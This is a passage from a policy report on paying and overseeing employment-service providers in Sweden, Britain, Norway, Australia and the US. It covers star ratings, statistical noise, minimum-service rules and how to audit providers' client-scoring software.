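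The agency's other idea is to pay a premium to providers with three or four stars, with a larger one for four. This comes closer to paying for added value, because the ratings take account of differences between clients in the same price level. A provider that does well with very hard clients would get the premium even with a low placement rate, while one with a high placement rate might not if its clients are easy. The agency would fund the premium by dropping its bonus for quick results, which it suspects may lead providers to focus on clients who already have good job chances.

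Of the 229 providers, 131 answered the survey, and most of them welcomed a premium. The agency sees several risks. Providers would wait longer for their money, which is hard on small firms, and very high outcome payments could tempt them to arrange with employers for jobs to last just long enough to trigger a payment. Because the ratings are relative, some providers would miss the premium even if all did well.

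Neither change was decided in February, and the agency warned that it might not have the resources for either. The politics have since become harder. After a television exposé of cheating by providers, the trade body Almega backed a payment model that rewards quality in *Efter UG*, an opinion piece published in Arbetsvärlden in September 2026. It also asked the agency to open providers' results to scrutiny again. In late November, three of the parties in the incoming government proposed spending 400 million kronor less on labour market programmes in 2027 and named Rusta och matcha in particular, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Miljardsmäll för Arbetsförmedlingen när regeringen enas om budget* (2026).

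### How the star ratings work

The agency has published ratings for the current programme every two months since January 2025. A provider gets a separate rating, from one to four stars, in each delivery area where it works. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Betygsmodellen i Rusta och matcha* (2025) sets out the formula, which in simplified form is:

score = sum of (1 ÷ job chance) for every client with a result, divided by the number of clients

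A client who finds work is worth 2.5 points if their chance of a job was 40%, and 10 points if it was 10%. The three-month and six-month results each make up half of the score, and part-time work earns half credit if the client wanted more hours. The model calculates each client's chance of finding work in the time they have had with the provider, so a quick result earns more points than a slow one.

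In the agency's worked example, a provider has 20 clients and four of them find work. All four stay for three months, for a total of 20.8 points, and three stay for six months, for 14.0 points. Adding half of each total gives 17.4, and dividing that by the 20 clients gives a score of 0.87.

A provider whose clients succeed as often as the model predicts should score 1 on average, because a client with a 10% chance of success earns the provider 10 points one time in ten. A score of 0.87 is about 13% below expectation. The agency rates each provider against others in the same region rather than against a pass mark of 1. Providers more than one standard deviation below the regional average get one star, and those more than one above get four.

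These weights push help towards hard clients. Ten hours with Cara raise a provider's expected total by 0.75 points, compared with 0.5 for Ben and 0.08 for Anna. The weights also magnify errors in low scores, as did the price formula that divided by the job chance.

The ratings also depend on how fair the underlying model is. The model resembles the statistical tool that caseworkers use to decide who joins the programme, and its inputs include gender, country of birth and disability. In November 2026, the Swedish data protection authority opened an inspection of the caseworkers' tool, partly because of press reports that it discriminates (Lund 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*). If a model underestimates the job chances of some group, the providers who serve that group will look better than they are.

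#### Clients who drop out

The rating excludes clients who leave the programme for a long list of reasons, including illness, misconduct and no longer wanting to take part. This protects providers from bad luck, but it also rewards them for losing clients. Suppose a provider has 20 clients, each with a 28% chance of finding a job, and five of them find work. Its score is 0.89. If five of the others stop coming, the score rises to 1.19 with no extra jobs. A provider with a triage tool would know which clients to discourage from staying in the programme.

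When the agency decides whether to end a contract, it also uses a second measure, the weighted result, which does count dropouts. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Kvalitetsvillkor för resultat i Rusta och matcha* (2026) lets it end a contract that is at least 22 months old if the provider has one star and a weighted result below 20% at two follow-ups in a row. A provider that gets a second star by losing clients therefore cannot lose its contract under this rule, whatever its weighted result. The proposed premium would depend only on the star rating.

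#### The contracts that ended in 2025

In June 2025, the agency ended 94 of its 1,101 contracts, which affected about 2,100 clients. It also refused about ten providers who applied to return to the same areas. It reports that the number of established contracts with a result under 20% fell from 329 to 271 by November. It calls this a positive trend but warns that it is too early for firm conclusions.

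The figures do not show that the remaining providers improved. The 94 contracts had results under 20%, so ending them should have cut the group from 329 to 235. By November it was 271, so more contracts had joined the group than had left it by improving. Some may have joined only because they had reached 22 months.

### How much of a result is luck

If 100 clients each have a 28% chance of finding a job, the number who find work will vary from one group of 100 to the next even if every provider is equally good. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.28 × 0.72), or about 4.5 jobs. A provider that gets 31 clients into work instead of the expected 28 may have added three jobs or may have been slightly lucky.

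The effect of luck shrinks only slowly as a provider serves more clients. It takes about 900 clients for the standard error to fall to 1.5 points, which makes a true gain of three points equal to two standard errors. A provider with that gain and that many clients would still pass the two-standard-error test only half the time. It would need about 1,750 clients to pass four times out of five.

The table shows how much of the spread in providers' results would reflect differences in their true added value, assuming those differences are typically three points. The last column shows what the commissioner would pay a provider that adds nothing, at £7,000 for each job above the expected number and with no penalty for falling short.

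| Clients | Standard error | Share of the spread that is real | Average payment for luck, per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.6 points | 7% | £300 |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 31% | £125 |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 64% | £63 |
| 900 | 1.5 points | 80% | £42 |

Sweden rates providers with as few as 18 clients, and ratings based on so few clients are noisy. Weighting results by each client's chance of finding a job adds to the noise, because one success with a client who is very unlikely to find work can change the score a lot. If half of the 18 clients have a 10% chance and half have a 46% chance, the standard error of the score is about 53% of the expected score, compared with 38% if all of them have a 28% chance.

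Many Swedish contracts are small. About 113,000 people joined the programme in its first year, an average of roughly 100 per contract. But Elmqvist (2024) notes in *Bättre matchning*, a report for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, that many providers have only a few clients.

A provider with 17 clients is too small for a rating, and the agency treats it as having one star. Whether it keeps the contract then depends on the 20% rule. If its clients have a true success rate of 28%, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer of the 17 will succeed, which puts it under 20% before any weighting. With 100 clients, the chance of falling under 20% is about 3%. The second follow-up gives little protection, because it comes two months after the first and ten of the twelve months of new clients it covers are the same.

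The 94 ended contracts averaged about 22 clients each. Small firms may really be worse, since they have less money to invest, but chance alone would also have made them more likely to lose their contracts.

A commissioner can reduce the problem by combining a provider's results across areas and years. The average Swedish provider has more than four contracts, so a rating of the whole firm would be based on about 500 new clients a year instead of 100. Almega has asked the agency to end agreements at the level of the company instead of the single contract, which would fit such a rating.

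Another option is to pull each result towards the average in proportion to how much of it is probably luck. If a provider's result were ten points above expectation, the commissioner would treat it as 0.7 points above if the provider had 18 clients, and eight points above if it had 900. Small providers would then not get large premiums or termination notices based on little evidence.

A larger number of clients does not remove errors in the expected results. If the official score is three points too low for a whole region, every provider there will look three points better than it is. Comparing providers within a region, as Sweden does, removes this error, but not one that affects only the kind of client a particular provider attracts.

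### Australia and the United States

Australia's Star Ratings used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each client characteristic and local labour market condition usually raises or lowers job outcomes. The government used these estimates to predict the results of each provider's site, then awarded stars based on how the site's actual results compared with the prediction and with other sites. It also moved clients from sites with few stars to sites with more. When Workforce Australia replaced jobactive in 2022, the government dropped the stars in favour of a broader performance framework that also covers service quality.

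Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US Department of Labor supplied a regression model that states could use to adjust each local centre's targets. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced this with negotiated targets, and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 brought statistical adjustment back. States now negotiate targets with the federal government using a model's predictions, and the government runs the model again at the end of the year using data on the clients the state actually served.

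Suppose a state agrees to a target of 72% of its clients being in work six months after leaving. It then serves more disabled clients than planned, and the model lowers the expected rate to 69%. If 63% are in work, the state has reached 91% of the adjusted target, compared with 88% of the original. A state fails if its average across a programme's measures is under 90%, and it loses some of its funds if it fails two years in a row. The adjustment therefore removes a reason to turn disabled people away.

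The American system compares states that each have many thousands of clients, so luck has little effect on the results. But its model uses the characteristics of whole caseloads, so it doesn't account for differences in how hard individual disabled clients are to place. Sweden estimates each person's chance of finding a job, which is more precise, but it judges much smaller groups, so luck has more effect. In either system, a provider can gain by choosing people whose prospects are better than the model predicts.

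### Assigning clients at random

A commissioner can avoid relying on a model to predict results by having a computer assign clients to providers at random. Two providers in one area then have the same expected results, and neither can gain from attracting easy clients. The comparison has to include clients who never start, as in the Norwegian trial, or a provider could improve its results by discouraging people from starting.

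Random assignment removes bias, but both providers' results still vary by chance. Each provider therefore needs about 1,800 clients before a three-percentage-point gap between them equals two standard errors. That is twice as many as when one provider's results are compared with a known chance of finding a job.

DWP, which assigned Work Programme clients at random, moved some new referrals from weaker contractors to stronger ones in 2013. Detroit's welfare-to-work programme assigned clients to contractors in rotation, which was close to random. Autor and Houseman (2010), in *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, used this to compare contractors that placed many people with temporary-work agencies and contractors that mostly placed them directly with employers. Direct placements raised later earnings and agency placements brought no lasting gain, but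 a placement metric would have counted both as successes.

The commissioner has to leave some people out of the programme to learn whether any provider adds value, because comparing providers with each other does not show this. The Swedish agency is doing so in an evaluation of the current programme, due by January 2027. About 64,000 people joined between September 2023 and April 2024 as part of a project with European funding, and the agency assigned some of them at random. The results should show whether the programme helps people with good job chances and people with poor ones, but they will not rate individual providers.

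The main argument against random assignment is that it removes clients' choice. The OECD report on Sweden argues that people who choose their provider get help that suits them better, and that providers have little reason to improve if they receive a fixed share of clients. However, 15% of Swedish clients in 2025 made no choice, and the agency sent them to the nearest provider with a free place. Based on the number of clients in the programme's first year, that is about 17,000 people a year.

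The agency plans to send more of these clients to nearby providers with good ratings. It could instead assign them at random among the nearby providers, and anyone who wanted to choose a provider still could. This would test whether four-star providers do better than one-star providers when neither can influence which clients they get. The comparison would apply only to people who do not choose, who may be harder to help than the rest.

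### Short-term results and lasting gains

Comparing a provider with the expected level, or with another provider, corrects for who its clients are but not for measuring results too early. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the government judged centres largely on whether people were in work, and at what wage, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) tested these measures using a large experiment in which 16 centres had randomly assigned applicants to receive services or not. The experiment let them estimate how much the programme had raised people's earnings over the following 18 and 30 months.

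The measures were a weak and sometimes misleading guide to those gains, partly because they favoured people who would have done well anyway. Adjusting for people's chances of finding a job corrects that bias. But training keeps people out of work while it lasts, and its benefits come later, so a centre that provides a lot of training can look worse at 13 weeks even after the adjustment.

Suppose a tool recommends one of two kinds of help for a client, and their true effects on the client's chance of being in work are these:

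| | After 13 weeks | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Job-search help | +10 points | +1 point |
| Six-month course | −15 points | +12 points |

A tool trained on results at 13 weeks will recommend job-search help, even if the developer has estimated added value perfectly. It will also steer providers away from clients who need a course first. A payment based on results above the expected level at 13 weeks would reward providers for following this advice, and their ratings would rise.

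Training the tool on 30-month results avoids this but is too slow to use on its own, because a tool built in 2027 would have to learn from people who joined in 2024 or earlier. A commissioner can also pay on six-month results, as Sweden does in part, and use tax records to follow randomly assigned clients for two or three years. If the providers or kinds of help that look best at six months do not also lead to higher earnings later, the commissioner should change what it pays for and require providers to retrain any tool that learned from the old results.

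## Setting a minimum service for every client

The provider still decides who gets help, whether the commissioner pays more for harder clients or only for results above the expected level. If it underestimates how much help would do for Cara, it may not help her even if it would be paid a lot for her result. A minimum service, or floor, limits this choice by contractually requiring the provider to give every client a certain amount of help, whatever it expects to earn from them.

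At an outcome payment of £4,000, the provider loses £160 by giving Cara ten hours of help. If the contract requires the ten hours, the commissioner can cover that loss with a higher service fee. Including the extra outcome payments, the commissioner then pays £400 more, or about £6,670 for each extra job. Each extra job cost £11,000 when it raised the outcome payment for clients like Cara to £7,000. If the commissioner does not cover the loss, the provider has less reason to enrol Cara.

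A floor requires hours of help but gives the provider no new reason to use them well. If reluctant help raises Cara's chance by only three points instead of six, each extra job costs about £13,300. The floor is better value than the higher price only if the compulsory hours raise her chance by at least 3.6 points, about 60% of what willing help would add.

### Sweden: from one rule to three

The version of Rusta och matcha that IFAU evaluated required a 30-minute meeting every fortnight, held in person at least once every four weeks. Lundin, Sibbmark and Söderström (2024, *Rusta och matcha*) surveyed people who were in the programme in September 2022, and about 17,000 of 63,181 answered. Only 67% said they had met their adviser for 30 minutes in the previous fortnight, even counting phone and video calls.

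Some of the others may have missed a single meeting because they were ill. But about 20% of clients clearly did not receive the minimum service, because they had never had a 30-minute meeting or did not normally meet their adviser every two weeks. The survey does not show whether providers failed to offer these meetings or clients failed to attend.

The rule may still have done some good. In the programme, 82% of clients normally met their adviser at least every two weeks. Among long-term unemployed people in the agency's own programme, 13% saw agency staff that often, though the question did not cover meetings with other organisations.

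The share of clients with a recent meeting was almost the same in levels A, B and C, at 67%, 67% and 68%. Clients under 25 were about 12 points less likely than those over 55 to have had a recent meeting, and disabled clients spent over an hour less a week on organised activities than other clients. The chance of a recent meeting fell by about one point with each extra month in the programme. Providers may have been giving up on people who stayed a long time, but the survey can't separate this from differences between those who stay and those who leave early.

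The current version of the programme replaced the single rule with meetings of 30, 45 and 60 minutes for levels A, B and C. The agency's own follow-up, *Framåt genom rustande och matchande leverantörstjänster* (Andersson, Fernström and colleagues, 2026), examined the support given to the 64,315 clients in its European-funded project.

| Per client | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
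| Required meeting time over four weeks | 1.0 hour | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Individual meetings reported per month | 1.8 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Share whose meetings reached the required time | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| All support reported per month | 10.7 hours | 12.1 hours | 13.8 hours |

Across all levels, the average was 12.6 hours of support a month, but the median was seven. A few very large entries raise the average, including some of about 176 hours in a month, as many as a full-time job.

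The rule required twice as much meeting time for level C clients as for level A clients, but level C clients got only 17% more. Under the old rule, the agency had found no difference between levels. Meetings became longer in the seventh month, when providers have to file a new plan for each client they keep, so the amount of contact seems to depend partly on paperwork.

Providers report these hours. The agency approves the reports automatically without asking clients, and nobody else has checked the meeting times with them. Providers also have more reason to record compulsory meetings than optional help. They reported that 48% of clients had taken part in an activity to build skills, but 93% of the clients who answered a survey said they had. The figures may therefore understate the optional support.

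### Norway: how an average became a standard

Norway's hourly-paid contracts set an average of ten hours a month and said the hours should vary with each client's needs, yet most clients got ten. An adviser can always match the average by giving everyone ten hours, but has to explain both figures after giving Cara 16 and Anna four.

Hernæs reports that the outcome-paid contracts replaced the set number of hours with the hours "deemed necessary" for the client to get or keep a job. It would have been hard to challenge a provider that decided Cara needed only one hour a month. Employment rates in the trial were almost the same under both contracts, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either wording.

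A commissioner can avoid both problems by setting a minimum well below what a typical client should get, without also setting an average. It should also check how hours vary between clients. If nearly everyone gets the same number, providers are probably treating the minimum as the standard.

### Britain: what enforcement cost providers

DWP's *Provider Guidance* of April 2024 sets Restart's fortnightly support at every 10 working days and its four-weekly face-to-face reviews at every 20. A provider that uses another method because of a client's health must record why, and DWP may ask for the record as evidence.

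The National Audit Office found that providers had mostly failed to meet the standards by September 2022, though they were improving. DWP wanted 95% of clients to get the fortnightly support. On average, 90.5% had received it up to then, but the share reached 95.4% in September, when seven of the 12 contract areas met the target. Only one area met every standard that month.

DWP could withhold up to 40% of a provider's average monthly fixed fee for poor performance. By the end of October 2022 it had deducted £2.3 million, or 0.8% of the fees it had paid, and deferred another £5.6 million until providers improved. The deductions come to about £9 for each of the roughly 250,000 people who had started by June 2022, less than the £20 cost of a half-hour meeting at £40 an hour. DWP said it did not withhold more because it wanted to improve providers' behaviour without cutting the money for the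 service.

DWP's checks were also slow and imprecise. Each month it inspected 100 records in each area, all from clients who had been on the scheme for seven months, so it learned about a missing first assessment at least five months late. With a sample of only 100, a provider that met the standard for exactly 95% of its clients would miss the 95% target by chance in nearly four months out of ten. Providers complained that the sampling was inconsistent and that the paperwork took time away from clients.

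In March 2022 DWP added a "technical pass" for cases where the client was at fault, for example by not replying to the provider's repeated attempts to arrange a meeting. The National Audit Office expects that this explains some of the later improvement. It may also partly explain why DWP's 2024 evaluation found the standards met while some clients still had no regular appointments.

DWP also surveyed about 6,000 clients at a time on their satisfaction. The average score was 6.5 out of 10, and in October 2022 DWP decided to aim for 7. A target for the average does little to prevent parking. If 80 clients give 7.5 and 20 parked clients give 2.5, the average is 6.5, and the provider can reach 7 by raising only the 80 clients' scores. A commissioner could instead set a target for the lowest-scoring fifth of clients.

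### When software makes the contact

A contact rule limits parking because it makes providers spend advisers' time on every client. But software can now send a personal message, hold a conversation or run a practice interview for almost nothing. Suppose a contract requires a half-hour contact every fortnight for a year, which takes 13 hours of an adviser's time and costs £520 per client. If the provider can automate every second contact, it saves £260 per client and 6,500 hours of advisers' time per 1,000 clients.

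Whether automated contact meets a minimum service requirement depends on how the requirement is worded. DWP's *Restart Scheme Guidance* requires providers to "engage with the claimant" at least once a fortnight. Serco's *Participant Charter* promises clients fortnightly contact that could be face to face or digital. Both phrases were presumably written with phone and video calls in mind, but neither excludes a chatbot. The Swedish rule is safer because it requires an adviser to hold the individual meeting.

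Providers can also use software to meet rules about documents. In September 2022, 87% of Restart clients had an action plan within eight weeks of referral, against a target of 95%. A language model could write a plan for every client overnight and update it every four weeks. DWP requires the client and the provider to sign the first plan, but their signatures don't prove that they discussed it.

Suppliers can also use missed appointments to get round a minimum service requirement. *Provider memo 04*, a British government notice to suppliers, required 99% of referrals to end in a start or a failure to attend within 15 working days, so a supplier could meet the standard even if nobody turned up. The technical pass requires evidence of several attempts to reach the client, and an automated dialler can produce that evidence for a whole caseload.

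### Four clauses

A commissioner could deal with these problems in the contract. The clauses below assume the Swedish levels and meeting lengths.

1. A contact counts towards the minimum only if an adviser and the client talk to each other for the required time, in person or by live phone or video call. Messages, chatbot sessions and group sessions do not count. A missed appointment does not count unless an adviser has personally tried to reach the client on two different days.
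2. In each quarter, the provider must spend at least 54% of its individual meeting time on clients in level C. The commissioner will adjust this share if the provider's mix of clients changes.
3. A client may ask for a person at any time, and an adviser must respond within two working days. The provider must tell clients when they are dealing with software, and may not report a client for failing to use it.
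4. If a client goes 28 days without substantive help, a senior adviser who does not normally work with them must speak to them within a week and record what will change. After 56 days, the provider must inform the commissioner, and the client may move to another provider.

The first clause still lets a provider offer chatbots and group sessions, which may be useful, but not in place of an adviser's time.

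The 54% comes from the Swedish mix of clients. Of every 100 people who joined, 25 were in level A, 32 in B and 43 in C. Their minimum meetings take 159 hours every four weeks, and 86 of those hours (54%) are for level C. At the averages that providers reported, level C got only about 45% of the meeting time. The clause matters most when software frees advisers' hours, because a provider could otherwise keep level C at the minimum and give all the extra time to people with better prospects. It has to be combined with the minimum, because a provider could also reach 54% by cutting everyone else's meetings.

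The same figures can be used to check staffing. A provider with 1,000 such clients needs 1,590 hours every four weeks for the minimum meetings. If each adviser has 100 hours for meetings in that time, the provider needs 16 advisers. If it employs eight, it cannot be holding all the required meetings, even if it records them as held. Sweden's current programme also limits the number of clients per adviser.

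The third clause matters because Restart is compulsory. If a client does not complete an activity the provider has made mandatory, the provider has to notify DWP, and the client's benefit can then be cut. Clients who cannot use or do not trust a chatbot should not face that risk.

The fourth clause needs a definition of substantive help. It could mean that in the past 28 days an adviser has worked on an application with the client, contacted an employer about them, or arranged training or specialist support that has begun. A fortnightly call to ask how things are going would satisfy the first clause but not this one. The commissioner should let the provider pause the 28-day period for a client who is ill or awaiting a health assessment, with a recorded reason and an end date.

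In Sweden, providers reported no activity for 5% of clients in an average month. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 clients would hold 50 reviews a month. If each review took an hour, they would cost £2,000 a month, or £2 per client. The clause sets a stricter test, so it would trigger more reviews.

### Cost, ceilings and freedom

One objection to a minimum service is its cost. Swedish clients stayed for an average of 165 days in level A, 186 in B and 210 in C. At £40 an hour, the minimum meetings over those stays would cost about £240, £400 and £600 a client. For 10,000 clients split across the levels as in Sweden, that is roughly £4.4 million, although providers would have held some of these meetings anyway. The spending may not bring many more people into work. In IFAU's trial, the earlier programme, which had a minimum service, gave people more support than the agency did but did not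 clearly raise employment. The National Audit Office could not tell whether missing the standards affected job outcomes on Restart.

The case for a minimum service therefore rests partly on fairness, because a government that makes people attend a programme or lose their benefits owes them some help in return. The cost is also a reason to make the minimum rise with need, so that the commissioner does not pay for an hour a fortnight for people like Anna, who will probably find work without it.

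Norway's ten hours support the objection that providers treat a minimum as a maximum, but the Swedish evidence is mixed. Level A clients got 80% more meeting time than the minimum and level B clients a third more, while level C clients got only 5% more. The risk seems greatest where providers don't want to give more than the minimum, as is usually the case with the clients who are hardest to place. The reserved share helps because it rises with the total time a provider spends on meetings.

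The last objection is that commissioners chose outcome payments so that providers could decide how to help people. A minimum of two hours a month leaves most of that freedom intact, since level C clients in Sweden got an average of 13.8 hours of support. Paperwork is a bigger burden than the minimum hours. Four of Restart's standards concern assessments and action plans, and a commissioner could drop most of them. Software can also satisfy these standards more easily than the others without helping anyone.

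A provider may also have a better idea than fortnightly meetings, such as an intensive three-week course followed by support on request. The commissioner could let it try this with a random half of its new clients and keep the minimum service for the rest. If the clients on the new programme do at least as well, including those in level C, the provider has earned an exemption from the minimum service.

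## Auditing the tool and the help each client receives

A provider can give every client the minimum service and still use a tool to move the rest of its advisers' time towards easy clients. An auditor can detect this only with records that few providers keep unless required to, so the contract has to require them. The tests below involve comparing the hours easy and hard clients get, changing one detail at a time in the records the tool reads, giving some clients help whatever their score, and checking paid outcomes against tax data. The examples assume a provider with 1,000 clients in one price group, and advisers and auditors who cost £40 an hour.

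### Contract terms

The contract should define a tool as any software whose output influences which clients get help, how much, what kind or when. A narrower term such as "profiling system" would let a provider leave out its appointment scheduler or a chatbot that reads case notes.

The provider should disclose what event each tool predicts and over what period, which data it uses, whose records it was trained on, and what happens to clients with high and low scores. The provider should also state the average outcome payments it has received for high scorers and for low scorers. A large gap would show that the tool sorts clients by how much they earn the provider, even if the score is marketed as something else.

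Each time the tool scores a client, the provider should store:

- the score, the date and the version of the tool
- the data that went in
- the action the tool recommended
- what staff did, and who decided it

A Restart client has 18 months from joining to reach a job outcome, so the provider should keep these records for about three years. Storing them costs almost nothing, since scoring 1,000 clients every fortnight produces only 26,000 records a year.

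The provider should also give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the data, the cut-offs or any standing instructions, and keep the old version working. If the tool relies on another company's language model, that company may withdraw the old version, so the provider can run a fixed set of 200 test records before and after each change and save both sets of answers.

Finally, the auditor needs the right to run the tool, so the provider's licence from its supplier has to allow this. That is much easier to negotiate before the provider buys the software. The same terms should bind subcontractors, who often employ the advisers.

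These terms reveal only the tools a provider admits to using. A manager could still paste case notes into a chatbot and ask which clients to call first. An auditor can look for this by asking several advisers separately how they decide whom to see, and by watching them open their lists in the morning. These checks take about two days and cost £640. A provider could defeat the audit more easily by losing the records, so the contract should treat a client with no records as one who received no help, and let the commissioner recover the service fee.

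### Hours of help across the official score

For the first test, the auditor sorts the clients in one price group by their official score at referral and divides them into fifths. The auditor then calculates how much adviser time the average client in each fifth received per month, before and after the tool came into use. The figures here are invented.

| Fifth of clients | Hours before the tool | Hours after the tool | Change |
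|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to place | 3.2 | 5.0 | +1.8 |
| Second | 3.0 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| Third | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Hardest to place | 2.8 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| All clients | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The average has not changed, so a commissioner who monitors only total hours would not notice that the hardest fifth of clients now get 57% less help. With 200 clients in each fifth, the provider has moved 600 of its 3,000 monthly hours, worth £24,000, from harder clients to easier ones. The provider would also pass a check on a minimum service of one half-hour meeting a fortnight, because the hardest clients still get 1.2 hours a month.

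The official score suits this test because the provider cannot alter it. Comparing clients within one price group also matters, because a difference in price could justify a difference in help.

Parking shows up much sooner in hours of help than in job results. In an earlier example, it took thousands of clients for the number of jobs to show that half were being parked. Suppose a provider has just 100 clients, 20 in each fifth, and hours have a standard deviation of two within each fifth. The gap between the easiest and hardest fifths has grown by 3.4 hours, from 0.4 to 3.8, and the standard error of that change is about 0.9 hours. Chance would almost never produce a change nearly four times its standard error.

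#### What else could explain the change

The tool may not be the cause of a fall in the hardest clients' hours of help. Several advisers who specialised in health problems may have left in the same month, or more of the hardest clients may have been waiting for medical assessments. The best way to check is to switch the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the advisers for three months and leave it off for the rest. If the hardest clients' hours fall by 1.6 with the tool and by 0.2 without it, the tool accounts for 1.4 of the lost hours.

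The provider may also reply that it gives more help to the clients who gain most from it. Auditors cannot check this from the hours alone, but they can with the test in which some clients get help regardless of their score.

Equal average hours across the fifths do not clear the provider either, because the provider's own score may separate clients whom the official score rates the same. Suppose every fifth averages three hours, but within each fifth the half that the provider's tool rates higher gets 4.5 hours and the other half gets 1.5. The auditor can detect this only by repeating the comparison with the provider's stored scores, which is one reason to require them in the contract.

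#### Whether the hours are real

The comparison takes little work, perhaps two days, if providers already report hours for each client. Its weak point is the reported hours. For the earlier version of Sweden's Rusta och matcha, Egebark and colleagues cite a survey in which the typical respondent reported about 3.5 hours of support a week, or some 15 a month, while providers' monthly reports implied six hours a month. The two figures cover partly different people, and clients may have counted activities that providers did not. But a gap that wide shows how much the reported hours depend on the definition. For this test, an hour should mean time an adviser spends talking to the client or working on that client's case.

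A provider that knows about the test can pad the records of its hardest clients. The auditor can phone some of those clients and ask whether the last recorded meeting took place and how long it lasted. If one in ten recorded meetings is false, 30 calls of 15 minutes each have a 96% chance of finding at least one, and they cost £300 in total. A provider can also raise its average by letting neglected clients drop out, so the auditor should also compare the dropout rate in each fifth.

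The fewer clients the auditor can check, the larger the penalty the commissioner needs. If parking a client saves the provider £200 and the auditor inspects one client in 20, the deduction for each parked client found must exceed £4,000 to remove the gain. If the records let the auditor check every client, any deduction over £200 is enough.

### Records that differ in one detail

The second test is of the tool itself. The auditor copies 200 client records and makes one change to each copy, such as adding a long-term back condition. The tool processes both versions, and the auditor compares the scores and recommended actions.

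Suppose the tool recommended a weekly appointment for all 200 original clients but recommends a monthly phone call for 30 of the copies with the back condition. The auditor should run the originals again before attributing the difference to the condition, because tools built on language models can give different answers to the same question. If six of the unchanged records also move to the monthly call, the condition accounts for about 24 of the 30 changes, or 12% of clients.

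People with health conditions find work less often, so an accurate tool will give them lower scores, and a lower score is not in itself a fault. The recommended action matters more. When adding a health condition lowers the score, most commissioners would want the tool to recommend more help. If it recommends less, the provider is automatically parking clients because of disability.

This test catches a tool that uses the detail directly but misses one that reaches the same result through related facts. The Flemish model seems to have done this when it wrongly flagged migrants more often without using their origin. The auditor can change several linked facts together, such as the health condition, the gap in employment it caused and the type of benefit that followed. But nobody can list every link, so the auditor should also compare the hours that disabled and non-disabled clients get within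 each fifth of the official score.

Testing with invented records requires no sensitive data about real people, but comparing real clients by health does. Developers of high-risk AI systems already had a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, which amended the EU's AI Act and took effect in July 2026, extends that basis to the organisations that use these systems. They may rely on it only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

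The test takes about three days and costs roughly £1,000. A provider could evade it by giving the auditor a version of the tool altered to pass. The auditor can check for this by rerunning 300 real records from the log and comparing the new scores with the stored ones. A language model is unlikely to reproduce its scores exactly, but the two sets should at least have the same average and mostly the same clients at the bottom. A provider could also leave the tool unchanged and adjust the cut-offs by hand, which only the comparison of hours would reveal.

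### Help for a random sample, whatever the score

So far the auditor can show that a provider moved help away from people with low scores, but not whether anyone missed out on a job as a result. Finding that out requires giving some of those clients the help anyway. After the provider has stored clients' scores, the commissioner's computer picks low scorers at random. Half of those picked get ten hours of an adviser's time, and the other half get whatever the tool recommends. Because both groups stay with the same provider, this measures the effect of the help, whereas assigning clients at random between providers compares the providers.

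The number of clients needed depends on how much the help adds. The table gives the number at which the test has about a four in five chance of detecting the gain.

| Chance of a job without and with help | Clients in each group | Cost of the help | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 14% | 420 | £168,000 | 25 |
| 20% and 32% | 205 | £82,000 | 25 |

This is by far the most expensive part of the audit, but most of the money pays for help that clients would otherwise not have received. If the help works as in the first row, each extra job costs about £6,700, the same as in the earlier calculation for Cara. Few providers have 840 low-scoring clients, so a commissioner would usually have to combine clients from several providers that use similar tools.

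If help raises the job chances of clients with low scores by only one percentage point, the provider can fairly say that its hours do more good elsewhere, and the commissioner may want to offer these clients a different kind of service. If it raises them by six or twelve points, the provider was wrong to treat low scores, which measured only the chance of getting a job, as a reason not to help. But at six points, helping these clients may still lose the provider money, so the commissioner may have to raise the price as well as change the tool.

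The sample also gives the developer recent records of low scorers who received help, so that a retrained tool does not learn only from low scorers who were neglected.

The results take a year or more if a job has to last six months to count. The test also measures only the effect of the help offered, and ten hours of interview practice may do little for someone who needs addiction treatment.

A provider that wants to keep its tool has a reason to give the sampled clients poor help, because bad results would seem to justify their low scores. The commissioner can make this harder by paying for the extra hours in full and adding the appointments to advisers' calendars without marking them as part of a test. The auditor should then check that the sampled clients got their ten hours and that the comparison group got no extra help.

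### Paid jobs and tax records

All of this assumes that recorded jobs are real. A provider paid by results has a strong interest in having jobs recorded, so the commissioner should check the records against data the provider does not control. Employers' monthly pay reports to the tax authority are the best candidate.

The choice of data source can affect the result, as a Swedish trial by Egebark and colleagues shows. In the employment service's own register, assigning people near the bottom cut-off to a provider raised the share who left for unsubsidised work within 14 months by 0.9 percentage points, on a base of 12.3%. The standard error was 0.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Tax data for the same people showed no clear gain in lasting work, although those data also count subsidised jobs.

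If providers were only better at getting clients to report new jobs, the payments are correct and the register just makes the providers look more effective than they are. But the researchers also say some clients may have left the register "for work" without starting a job, in which case the commissioner would be paying for jobs that do not exist.

An auditor can find out which is true by checking each paid outcome against the tax data. Suppose a provider has claimed 500 outcomes, and 40 of those clients had no wages in the months it claimed for. At 19,000 kronor each, half the full outcome payment for the hardest level in the Swedish programme, the commissioner has overpaid by 760,000 kronor. If all 500 clients had wages in those months, they were in work.

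#### The Swedish plan

Swedish providers spend a lot of time collecting employers' certificates to prove that clients are in work, as do officials in interpreting them. Arbetsförmedlingen, the public employment service, announced in February 2026 that it planned to verify jobs with tax data during the year. Providers would get the full payment if a client earned about 22,000 kronor a month and half of it if the client earned 11,000, and both thresholds would rise with wages.

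The Swedish government has already made a similar check compulsory for a related wage subsidy. Under an ordinance of 26 February 2026, *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2022:807) om statlig ersättning för arbete* in Svensk författningssamling, the Social Insurance Agency must look up the wage an employer has reported for a worker before each monthly payment. Britain's Restart scheme already bases its outcome payments on payroll data.

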